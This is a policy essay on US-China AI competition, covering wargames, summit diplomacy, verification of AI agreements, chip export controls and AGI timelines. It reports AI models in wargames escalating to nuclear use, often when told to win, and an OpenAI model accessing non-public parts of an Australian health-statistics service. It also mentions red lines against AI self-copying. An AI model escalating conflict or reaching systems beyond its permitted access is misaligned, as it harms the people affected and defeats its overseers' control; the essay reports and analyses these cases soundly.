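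CSIS says the exercise demonstrated how well a trained agent can mimic Beijing, and notes that the attacks on ports resembled those of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by China. But an agent trained on past Chinese operations should produce similar attacks. It is much harder to establish whether the agent would make the same choices as Chinese commanders in an unfamiliar crisis, and one game against members of Congress isn't enough to do so.

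*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), a study by two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, gives another reason for caution. They had AI models play Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with a long-running border dispute. In the first version, both sides staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons and a modest advantage, and the two sides again avoided war, this time without the demonstrations. In the last, the analysts told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game ended in nuclear attacks.

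Earlier experiments had found AI players much more warlike. Kenneth Payne, for example, found that they used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of his simulations. Other researchers attribute this to the models' training material, which contains a lot of deterrence theory and few examples of de-escalation. League and Dawson suspect that the goals set by game designers are the cause, but they ran each version only a few times and admit that they can't tell which explanation is right. Their game also let players invent moves, while Payne's had them choose from a menu.

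If goals do turn out to be the cause, the result would be relevant to the argument about race framing, because an instruction to win started a war between these players and a shift in the military balance did not. Critics of the framing think something similar about governments, that a rival's growing strength is less dangerous than the conviction that one side must win. The comparison is only an analogy for now, since the players were language models, which may also repeat history instead of reasoning about it. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened before. A model playing Beijing might likewise attack because so many of the stories it learned from end in an attack.

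### Experiments on race framing

Survey experiments can randomly assign the message each person hears, which these games haven't done. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of a 2019 report on American attitudes, includes one. Some respondents read that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Others read a warning that an arms race could lead to catastrophe, or an appeal to use AI for the good of humanity. The researchers then asked whether America should invest more in military AI and whether it should work with China to avoid an arms race.

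Only one message, the warning about the risks of an arms race, had much effect. It reduced agreement with more military investment by 27 per cent, and people who read it were more likely to see investment and cooperation as incompatible. Most other respondents supported both, much as American officials have sometimes talked about winning the race and negotiating with China in the same speech.

The experiment is weak evidence that race talk makes the public more confrontational, since the message about staying ahead barely changed respondents' answers. But all the respondents, including those who got no further message, had first read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore compared different lessons to draw from a race, with no group that read about AI without one. The respondents also answered years before ChatGPT was released. There still seems to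 be no clean test in which some people read that AI will have a permanent winner and others read about ordinary competition.

Americans' views on AI leadership vary with how polls ask about it. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, respondents rated the importance of American dominance from 0 to 10, and RAND concluded that the public broadly shares the White House's view of a competitive race. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI, and only 22 per cent said it was not too important or not important at all. But in an April poll reported in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most voters preferred stricter rules for AI even if that might hand China the lead. Many Americans apparently want the United States to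 lead but wouldn't give up safety rules for it.

People in the two leading AI countries are also less keen on international rules than people elsewhere. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK prefer international to national regulation, while Chinese respondents prefer national regulation and Americans have no clear preference. Race framing might explain this, but so might people in powerful countries expecting their own governments to write good rules. The study also finds that people who see AI as riskier care more about safety than innovation, but this is again only a correlation.

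These surveys are weak evidence about a crisis, because a handful of people would decide whether to attack a data centre, probably without consulting voters.

### Why the games look more alarming than RAND's estimate

Burdette and Demelash judged a preventive war over AGI unlikely in absolute terms, while the facilitators of Intelligence Rising came away more worried about war. Both could be right, because game designers start with a crisis, while an estimate of absolute risk must also account for the futures in which no crisis happens.

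Wargames can make war look more likely than it is if they start from a dangerous situation that may never arise. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 5 per cent chance that one country will ever be visibly close to a decisive lead while its rival can still attack, and that the rival would then attack one time in five. Players who behaved realistically would start a war in a fifth of games set in that situation, but the overall chance of such a war would be 1 per cent. Designers who want an interesting game about AGI choose largely the same conditions that Burdette and Demelash found most dangerous.

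A game therefore can't support the critics' claim that leaders will come to see AI as decisive, because the designer has usually decided that in advance, as Root does with the payoffs in a formal model. Designers also have their own opinions. CSIS introduces Red Kraken by saying that China had just declared its intention to dominate the United States in the AI race. This is CSIS's interpretation of a speech in which Xi presented Beijing as the leader of a new global AI order, and a Chinese diplomat would surely interpret the speech differently.

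Most players are also Western. An American playing Xi shows how Americans expect Xi to act, and an agent trained on Chinese hacking may not be a much better guide to Beijing's behavior. Western players may therefore have China attack over a decisive advantage that Beijing doesn't believe AI offers.

The small number of runs is another difficulty. If one crisis in ten led to an attack, six independent runs would have about an even chance of including no attacks. The 43 games of Intelligence Rising would give better evidence, but only if the facilitators had run and recorded them all in the same way. Girven says the goal of RAND's exercises is "not prediction but preparedness", and six good discussions may be enough for that purpose.

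Players face no real consequences for starting a war. League and Dawson say that games give players a strong bias towards action, and a two-hour session makes it hard to wait for more information, which is what governments do most often in a crisis. This probably makes games more violent than reality. However, players are also rested, they can usually trust what the facilitator tells them, and no general or voter is demanding that they act. A two-hour game can't test how leaders behave over a long crisis, and they might be more careful than players at the start but less careful after three weeks.

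## The diplomatic record: has the race made cooperation on AI risk harder?

In RAND's crisis game, the players who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with Beijing. Triolo's fifth premise is that a race makes real governments unwilling even to discuss slowing down, and events since 2023 support this. But the United States and China have kept discussing other AI risks. In September 2026, about two weeks after Washington accused Chinese companies of copying American models, the two governments agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other about accidents.

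### From Bletchley to Singapore, 2023 to 2025

Britain invited China to the first international AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, over the objections of Liz Truss, a former prime minister. The United States had widened its chip controls two weeks earlier. China still sent a vice-minister, and it joined the United States in signing a declaration that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". On the second day, allied governments and companies met without China and agreed on plans to test new models.

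Later that month Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, the day Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese chips and electric cars. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions, and the meeting produced no agreement. In August China said a second round would follow, but none took place before Biden left office, and neither government has explained why.

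The two governments made more progress in Lima that November, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The statement was not binding and was probably easy to agree to, since no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war. Neither government withdrew it in December, when each imposed new export restrictions on the other.

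The Trump administration took a harder line at the Paris summit in February 2025. Vice-President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI, and the United States refused to sign the closing statement, which China signed. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, said in Paris that bad relations between the two countries were harming efforts to manage AI's risks. But the disagreement was not simply between the two rivals, because Britain also refused to sign, partly because it thought the statement did not address national security enough.

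Scientists found it easier to agree. In April 2025 more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including researchers from American AI companies and Chinese universities, met in Singapore to list safety research that competitors could share. The resulting Singapore Consensus covers ways to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and control them after release. Its rationale is that rivals can gain from some joint work on safety, as competing aircraft makers do. The leading Chinese AI companies stayed away, as Triolo noted, so the agreement had the least support among the people who build the models.

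A smaller group of scientists has met privately since October 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval or helping to make weapons of mass destruction. In unofficial talks like these, scientists can work out proposals before governments are ready to discuss them, but they can't bind anyone to the results.

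### The three Trump–Xi meetings of 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 led to a new Board of Trade. Ng lists better communication about AI risks among the combined results of the May and September meetings, but the specific arrangements date from September.

Just before Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two countries' trade teams also discussed AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After the summit, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which match almost word for word, so officials had presumably negotiated the text. The Chinese government called the technology AI, whereas the White House, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid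 AI tensions* (2026), called it "super intelligence" and said both sides had agreed to use the term.

The leaders also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum could matter more than the AI channel, since it would also apply to military crises involving AI.

In a November speech, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the dialogue was meant to protect both countries from AI's risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He expected American officials to bring up safety checks on advanced models before release and human authority over important decisions. China's public summary listed neither topic, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).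 As of 17 November, the two governments hadn't announced a date for the exchange promised for that month, or said who would staff the incident channel, what counted as an incident or what should happen after a warning.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they wanted at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he told other leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain the technology, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

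The next day, Bessent announced a more specific result, saying the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But Bessent referred to "any military decisions" at one point and "major" operations at another. A drone that chooses its own target might break a rule covering all military decisions but not one limited to major operations.

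The Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a military pledge. In it, Xi calls on the two countries to coordinate on AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Until Beijing confirms Bessent's version, the Lima statement remains the firmer commitment.

Xi and Trump also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, and the three announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set out no steps to limit their arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But in his published remarks Xi left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts.

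As of early December, Washington and Beijing do not appear to have announced any further agreement on AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet again mid-month at the G20 summit in Miami.

The table sets each of the main official meetings beside an American measure against China from about the same time.

| Meeting | American measure | What they agreed on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Wider chip controls, two weeks before | Advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm |
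| Geneva, May 2024 | Higher tariffs, the same day | Nothing |
| Lima, November 2024 | Tighter chip controls, 16 days after | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| Washington, September 2026 | Accusation of model copying, about two weeks before | A dialogue and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Tighter chip rules, three days before | Undefined "guardrails" and, in Bessent's account, human involvement in military decisions |

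American pressure hasn't stopped China from talking about AI or signing documents. But five meetings are a small sample, and the relationship in September 2026 was better than it appears from the table. Washington had been loosening its chip controls for much of the previous year, the truce was holding, and Trump got on well with Xi. The stricter chip rules of November are therefore a harder test of the new dialogue than anything before them.

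The dialogue also grew out of trade talks, and Bessent, the main American voice on it, is a trade negotiator. The link to trade helped the dialogue progress while both governments wanted a deal, but either could use the dialogue as leverage if the truce lapses in January. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports analysts' warnings that the new chip rules, the unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington could all strain relations.

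### Where rivalry has got in the way

Blacklisting has probably done the most direct harm to scientific contact. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign a set of safety commitments for advanced AI. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its export blacklist for helping China's military modernise. Two months later the department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had helped host the scientists' meeting on red lines the year before. The United States may have had good military reasons for both decisions, but it penalised two of the Chinese organisations that had done most to join international work on AI safety.

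The blacklist restricts exports of goods, software and technology, but it does not ban conversation, and published research is generally exempt. Organisations often avoid more than the law requires because they fear breaking it. In May 2019, shortly after the United States blacklisted Huawei, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, an American professional body, barred Huawei's employees from reviewing papers for its journals. It reversed this within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. But American companies did not get a rule clearly allowing them to work with Huawei on technical standards until June 2020. A similar exemption for AI safety research would have little downside for the United States and would remove one reason for Chinese companies to miss meetings like the one in Singapore.

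China has restricted contact as well. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials reportedly feared that the travellers would reveal secrets about China's progress, or that the Americans would detain them as bargaining chips. The AI contest itself has produced this secrecy, which keeps away the people who know most about Chinese models. Changing American blacklists would not be enough to bring them back.

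Company secrecy is a separate obstacle. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia's government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and the news came out during Xi's visit to Washington. The Straits Times' opinion article *US v China* (2026) argues that the incident raised the prospect of AI committing hostile acts that no politician had ordered. An incident channel between governments would not have helped Australia in June, because governments can pass on only what their companies tell them.

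Some Americans openly suspect that safety proposals are a trick. Trump, for example, has argued that China would gain most from a slowdown. Similar suspicion on the Chinese side is harder to document, but Chinese officials did use the Geneva talks on AI risk to protest against American restrictions. A government that thinks its rival wants to hold back its technology has an obvious reason to distrust proposals for limits.

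Domestic politics has also narrowed cooperation. The United States and China signed an agreement on joint scientific research in 1979, and in 2023 Republican members of Congress urged the Biden administration to let it expire. To keep some scientific contact, the administration renewed it in December 2024, but only for basic research. The renewed agreement excludes critical and emerging technologies such as AI, the subject on which the two countries arguably needed contact most.

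Some talks between the United States and China have broken down over Taiwan rather than AI. China stopped nuclear arms control talks after a meeting in November 2023, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association. In August 2022 it suspended talks on climate change and military matters after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited the island. China has never publicly blamed chip controls for ending talks on AI. Its past behaviour suggests that a large arms sale to Taiwan is more likely than chip controls to disrupt the new dialogue.

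### The copying dispute as a test

In an advisory on 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation means sending a stronger model many questions and training another model to produce similar answers, which doesn't require stealing the stronger model's weights. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products.

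The AI talks went ahead less than two weeks after this accusation, and Xi agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel within the month. If rivalry prevented cooperation, the accusation should have done so, because it concerned the most valuable technology in the contest, named some of China's best-known companies and came just before a summit. Officials had already argued about the practice in July, when the Chinese side reportedly defended it as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Beijing may have treated the advisory as just another trade complaint.

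The dispute is more likely to limit what the two sides can share. To test an American model for dangerous behaviour, Chinese researchers would need to send it many unusual questions and keep the answers, which is also how a company gathers material for distillation. The American company would have to decide whether it was seeing safety testing or distillation. Researchers could avoid this problem by running agreed tests on the owner's computers and sharing only the scores, but then they would have to trust the owner to test the right model.

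The accusation is also hard to reconcile with Trump's argument against a slowdown. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. If so, a pause in American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have nothing better to copy, and China would gain much less from the pause than Trump suggested. But two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one of several factors. If they are right, China could keep advancing during an American pause, and Trump's worry would be more justified.

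### Agreements between enemies

The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other at least as much as the United States and China do now, but they still made agreements. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages. The two governments set up a direct link the next year. Berkowitz notes that the new AI channel has been compared to the 1963 link.

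A 1971 agreement is a closer precedent. Each government promised to tell the other immediately about any accidental or unauthorised event that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and about unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems. This gave officials some idea of when to call, but the AI channel has no such list. Christopher LaRoche, whose article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is one of EconoTimes's sources, warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

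Moscow and Washington also reached agreements in one area while competing in another, even during wars. In May 1972 President Nixon mined the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, and later that month he signed limits on nuclear missiles and missile defences in Moscow. According to AsiaOne, Bessent makes a similar claim about AI, saying that the pledge on military decisions has "nothing to do with competition".

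The balance of power seems to have mattered more than goodwill. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it offered to give them up once an international authority controlled nuclear technology everywhere. The Soviet Union would have had to accept inspection while the Americans still had their bombs, and it refused. Limits on long-range missiles came only after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. This history counts against Aschenbrenner's plan to build a large lead in AI and then bargain from strength. The September 2026 agreement fits the pattern better, since Berkowitz reads it as an American admission that China is a serious competitor.

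The comparison with Cold War arms control is limited because the United States and the Soviet Union owned the weapons they were regulating. Trump and Xi would have to regulate products that private companies sell to much of the world, and Trump doesn't want to regulate them at home. The lack of any limit on AI development may therefore have little to do with China. The United States refused to sign the Paris statement even though many of its allies did, and it would probably resist binding rules even if China had no AI industry.

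Analysts who wrote before the September summit expected roughly what happened. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (2026), Gewirtz and Sheehan, two China specialists, one of them a former Biden official, write that the countries "aren't ready to slow down" but still have plenty to discuss. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) takes a similar view, though its full title adds that readers shouldn't count the two leaders out either. It notes that fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the summit agenda.

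Others favour small steps. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, though he warns that distrust could hold back even those. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before they face an emergency. Regular talks would also make the channel less dependent on Trump and Xi's friendship. ABC News reports that Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees the working groups and military contacts as an attempt to make the present calm last.

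### What needs trust and what inspectors could check

Nobody can check compliance with most of the agreements reached so far. No country will let foreign inspectors examine the software in its nuclear command system, and engineers could change that software after an inspection. The Lima statement will therefore last only as long as each leader has his own reasons to keep it. The pledge Bessent described also can't be checked, and it is more tempting to break because a commander whose weapons wait for human approval may lose a battle to one whose weapons don't.

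The incident channel depends on trust, which is hardest to maintain during a crisis. Suppose an American model shuts down part of a Chinese power grid and Washington calls to say that this was an accident. A government that had done it deliberately would say the same, so Chinese officials would want to see technical records, which might reveal how the model works. They could probably accept the explanation and wait if the incident were small, but during a crisis over Taiwan they might not even answer the call. China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

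Limits on AI development would need less trust, because they concern chips and buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how two hostile, well-funded governments could check each other's compliance. Scher and Thiergart worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears that superintelligence would cause human extinction. The paper considers three tasks: finding AI chips, confirming that known chips are not training a very large model, and confirming that safety test results are genuine.

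Finding the chips is the easiest task. Inspectors could visit data centres now, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Future chips might report their own locations by measuring how long signals take to reach servers in known places. A government could fake a chip's location by extracting its secret key, so these chips would need strong protection against tampering. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because few factories make advanced chips and companies can increasingly spread one training run over many sites.

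Checking what the chips are doing is much harder. One method is to account for their time. Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 20 million chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one chip working for an hour. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. To rule out a banned run, inspectors would have to account for at least 52 million of them, or about 72 per cent. If a developer could secretly split the run across ten such centres, it would need to hide only 2 million chip-hours at each, and inspectors would have to account for more than 97 per cent at every one.

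Inspectors could check part of a declared workload by rerunning it, but they would need a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak the code. Scher and Thiergart find it more promising to limit how much data can pass in and out of a small group of chips, perhaps 128. The group could still answer users' questions, since text takes up little space, but it could not efficiently join a large training run, in which chips must constantly exchange far more data. Inspectors could enforce this limit without reading anyone's code, although they would need access to the building.

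For safety tests, secure hardware could run only code that both countries had approved and show that the tested model was the one in use. Existing chips may not be secure enough to withstand a determined government. Researchers also don't yet have reliable tests for many of the dangers such an agreement would cover, and better hardware won't solve that problem.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that many agreements could probably be checked even if governments needed them very soon, because physical access can make up for missing technology. But most of the methods still need years of work, and they assume strong political will from the start, which Washington and Beijing lack. American inspectors were stationed at the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk from 1988, which shows that rivals can accept intrusive checks, but Moscow let them in only after it had decided that it wanted a treaty.

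Verification reduces the need to trust a rival's promises, but governments must still want a limit. Even a government that wants one may fear that inspectors would learn too much about its best models. Governments are therefore more likely to accept methods that reveal only where chips are, or how much data flows between them, than methods that require access to code.

Chip controls can make inspection both easier and harder. Scher and Thiergart point out that keeping advanced chips in fewer countries reduces the number of governments that would have to accept inspection. But the controls also give China more reason to make its own chips. Today an inspector could trace most advanced AI chips by starting from TSMC's production records. As Chinese factories make more of these chips, TSMC's records will cover a smaller share, and a count made without Beijing's agreement would miss the Chinese-made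 ones.

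## Are the costs worth bearing only if AGI is near?

Chip controls have brought retaliation and may add to the risk of war, so they need to benefit the United States enough to justify those harms. Many people on both sides of the debate think the controls will do so only if AGI arrives soon. The International Center for Law and Economics (2025) calls this question of timing "fundamental", because controls could keep China from using advanced AI at scale if the technology is two or three years away.

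If the controls were meant only to win a race to AGI, their costs would be worth bearing only if AGI were near. But they also have military purposes that don't depend on AGI, and if AGI is near, the danger of war is greater too.

### The argument as an inequality

The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Denying China chips gives the United States a temporary lead in AI.
2. That lead matters greatly only if AGI arrives while it lasts.
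3. Retaliation and added war risk cost something in every year of denial.
4. Denial is therefore worth its costs only if AGI is near.

Let P be the chance that AGI arrives while the lead lasts, and G the gain from leading at that moment. Let T be the number of years of denial and C the yearly cost. Denial pays when

P × G > T × C.

G should include only the difference that denial makes, since American companies might lead without it.

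The numbers in this table are illustrative. Each year of denial costs 1 unit, leading when AGI arrives is worth 20 units, and denial continues until then. The later AGI arrives, the less likely the lead is to survive, because China has more time to build its own chips.

| AGI arrives in | Chance the lead still exists | Expected gain | Total cost | Does denial pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 60% | 12 | 3 | Yes |
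| 8 years | 40% | 8 | 8 | Breaks even |
| 20 years | 5% | 1 | 20 | No |

A government can decide each year whether to continue, though, rather than committing itself for 20 years. If each year of denial extends the lead by a year, continuing is worthwhile whenever the chance of AGI in that extra year is above C divided by G, or 5 per cent here. Someone who thinks AGI will probably take 15 years, but sees a 6 per cent chance of it in each of the next few years, should keep the controls for now. The decision depends on how likely an early arrival is, which a single best guess of the date can hide.

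People who expect a decisive strategic advantage would object that 20 is far too low. If leading were worth 1,000, denial would be worthwhile even in the 20-year case, because 5 per cent of 1,000 is 50. The timelines argument therefore holds only if the value of leading is limited. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that it is, because competitors will probably match any first mover in AI before long. On that view, a government that drops safety rules to get ahead accepts "permanent risks for temporary benefits".

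### How soon forecasters expect AGI

In January 2026 Amodei thought that AGI was one to two years away. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thought it would take three to five years or perhaps ten, according to eWeek's *Anthropic CEO*. By October Hassabis had shortened his estimate to two or three years, The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (2026). In November his co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65 per cent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

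These forecasters all work for companies trying to build AGI, and their predicted dates can slip. *Against racing to AGI* cites Amodei's 2024 statement that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields could come "as early as 2026".

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) took the opposite view and defended the decision to sell H200 chips to China. It argued that AI progress had levelled off and that, without a clear route to superintelligence, strict controls would achieve little and would shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's biggest chip market.

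Brookings' reasoning is sound if AI has levelled off, but that premise has become outdated since February. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, concludes that models can't yet build their successors without human help but may soon be able to. By Brookings' logic, the case for strict controls is now stronger than it was in February.

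Even so, the answer depends on AGI's effects as well as its timing. Rhodium Group asks whether full self-improvement would give the leading country a decisive advantage or have gradual effects. Anthropic and many hawks expect a decisive advantage and want tighter controls immediately. Jensen Huang of Nvidia treats self-improvement as one more step in ordinary development. If he is right, G would be modest even if AGI arrived next year.

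### How long a lead from denial would last

Controls on chipmaking equipment have worked better than controls on chips. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* finds that the equipment controls have significantly slowed the growth of China's chipmaking. In the near term, they have also largely kept China from going beyond 7-nanometre chips, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. By comparison, TSMC started mass production of 2-nanometre chips in 2025.

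Chips themselves are easier to smuggle. In *No Red Flags* (2026), Nanos, Patel and Sherman calculate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China. A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives smuggling as one reason chips can't be a permanent choke point.

The gap between the two countries' best models is harder to interpret. In spring 2026, Graylin reported for Asia Society that it had narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening its controls. By late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible gap at up to nine months and blamed export controls and the American crackdown on copying models. Tao (2026) reports in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances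 domestic alternatives* that CNBC expects the gap to widen through 2027 for similar reasons.

A nine-month lead could persist for years if both countries advance at the same rate. It would raise P without raising G much, unless nine months was long enough for the leader to do something its rival couldn't undo.

Rhodium Group estimates that strict American enforcement would raise the US advantage in 2027 from about 6 times China's computing power to 12 times. The looser policy it also considers would let Chinese companies rent American computing power through the big US cloud providers. By 2030 the result would depend heavily on China's own factories.

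| American advantage in computing power, 2030 | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser policy | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement helps the United States in either column. But suppose strict controls cause China's production to grow quickly when it would otherwise have grown slowly. The gap in 2030 would then be 5 times with or without strict controls, so they would have gained nothing by that year. This is Huang's case for selling. It probably exaggerates the effect of American policy, because Beijing is already limiting purchases of American chips. Strict controls would still produce a larger gap in 2027, which is why they appeal most to people with short timelines.

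Controls also take time to work. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that it was already too late for decisions about where to make chips to influence a very early AGI, and that if AI developed slowly, countries would gain more from using it well than from making the chips. Erich Grunewald, who has researched chip policy, replied that chip controls adopted in 2025 could affect Chinese models by 2027 and equipment controls by about 2030, with effects lasting well into the 2030s. The post's writer then accepted that export controls would probably matter, even if policies on chip production wouldn't.

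In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who supports the controls, expects Congress to adopt both kinds soon. He expects a ban of at least 18 months on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, and a ban on sales of a Dutch machine that China needs to make its better chips. The chip ban suits someone who expects AGI by 2028. Grunewald estimates that the machine ban would hardly affect AI models before the early 2030s, so it makes more sense for someone who expects AGI later or wants to slow China for military reasons.

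In an endnote to his Cairo Review essay, Triolo writes that some supporters of the controls now admit they could take a decade to give American companies a clear advantage. He adds that AGI will probably be close well before then, and that China's chip industry will have made huge progress. To illustrate, suppose the chance of a lead is zero after 3 years, 10 per cent after 8 and 50 per cent after 20. The expected gains from denial are then 0, 2 and 10, which are less than the respective costs of 3, 8 and 20.

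Triolo doesn't name these supporters. Rhodium Group expects strict enforcement to show results in computing power within a year. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as a clear advantage, since a company can have far more chips than its rival but only a slightly better model.

### Eight possible worlds

Jake Sullivan, who oversaw the first chip controls as Biden's national security adviser, accepts that their value depends on the future of AI. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he and Tal Feldman describe eight possible worlds. They differ in whether superintelligence is achievable, whether rivals can easily catch up, and whether China is racing. This is how they rate export controls in the four worlds where China is racing:

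| | Catching up is hard | Catching up is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is achievable | Tighten them as far as enforcement allows | They buy some time, but are useless if China has good chips of its own |
| AI progress levels off | They still help to slow China | They help less and could even backfire |

On this view, controls can be worth more in a world without superintelligence than in one with it, provided catching up is hard. Supporters of the timelines argument leave this out because they assume a lead in ordinary AI has little value.

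Sullivan has an obvious interest in finding that his policy makes sense in several futures. But he and Feldman also describe futures in which it fails, and they recommend policies that would work in several futures or that Washington could reverse.

### Reasons for chip controls that do not depend on AGI

The main reason for chip controls that doesn't depend on AGI being near is military. According to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, the Biden administration wanted to weaken China's AI and supercomputing, and to stop China from making advanced chips or the machines that produce them. Supercomputers help engineers design weapons whether or not anyone builds AGI. Even ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025), which calls the chip policy largely a failure, supports keeping advanced AI technology from the Chinese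 military. But it objects to cutting American companies off from the whole Chinese market.

Triolo thinks the military case rests on a misunderstanding. He writes in The Cairo Review that China's leading AI companies are civilian, with few or no links to the military. He also argues that no Chinese military supplier would send sensitive data to rented computers abroad, so controls on overseas data centres can't have much military effect. This second argument is persuasive. The first is less persuasive because, as Graylin, also a critic of the controls, acknowledges, the Chinese state can direct these companies when it thinks vital interests are at stake.

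It's also doubtful that the newest model gives an army much of an advantage. Graylin cites reports that American forces planned recent operations against Iran with a model that was 20 months old, because approving a newer one can take more than a year. If armies use models that old, a lead of two or nine months will make little difference on the battlefield.

The number of chips may matter more. Peter, a commenter on the forum post who works on chip export policy, points out that a country with ten times as much computing power could run ten times as many AI agents, even if its rival's models were equally good. It could, for example, search far more software for weaknesses. On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency and major technology companies urged organisations to upgrade their encryption because advances in AI had put current systems at risk. A government can worry about this risk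 without holding any view on AGI.

Supporters also want to limit China's use of AI to watch and control its own people. Amodei has argued against selling the Communist Party the means to build a totalitarian state with AI. The controls are poorly suited to this aim, since China's camera networks are older than the controls and don't need the best processors. The controls might do more to slow newer kinds of surveillance, in which AI models read and summarise the messages of hundreds of millions of people.

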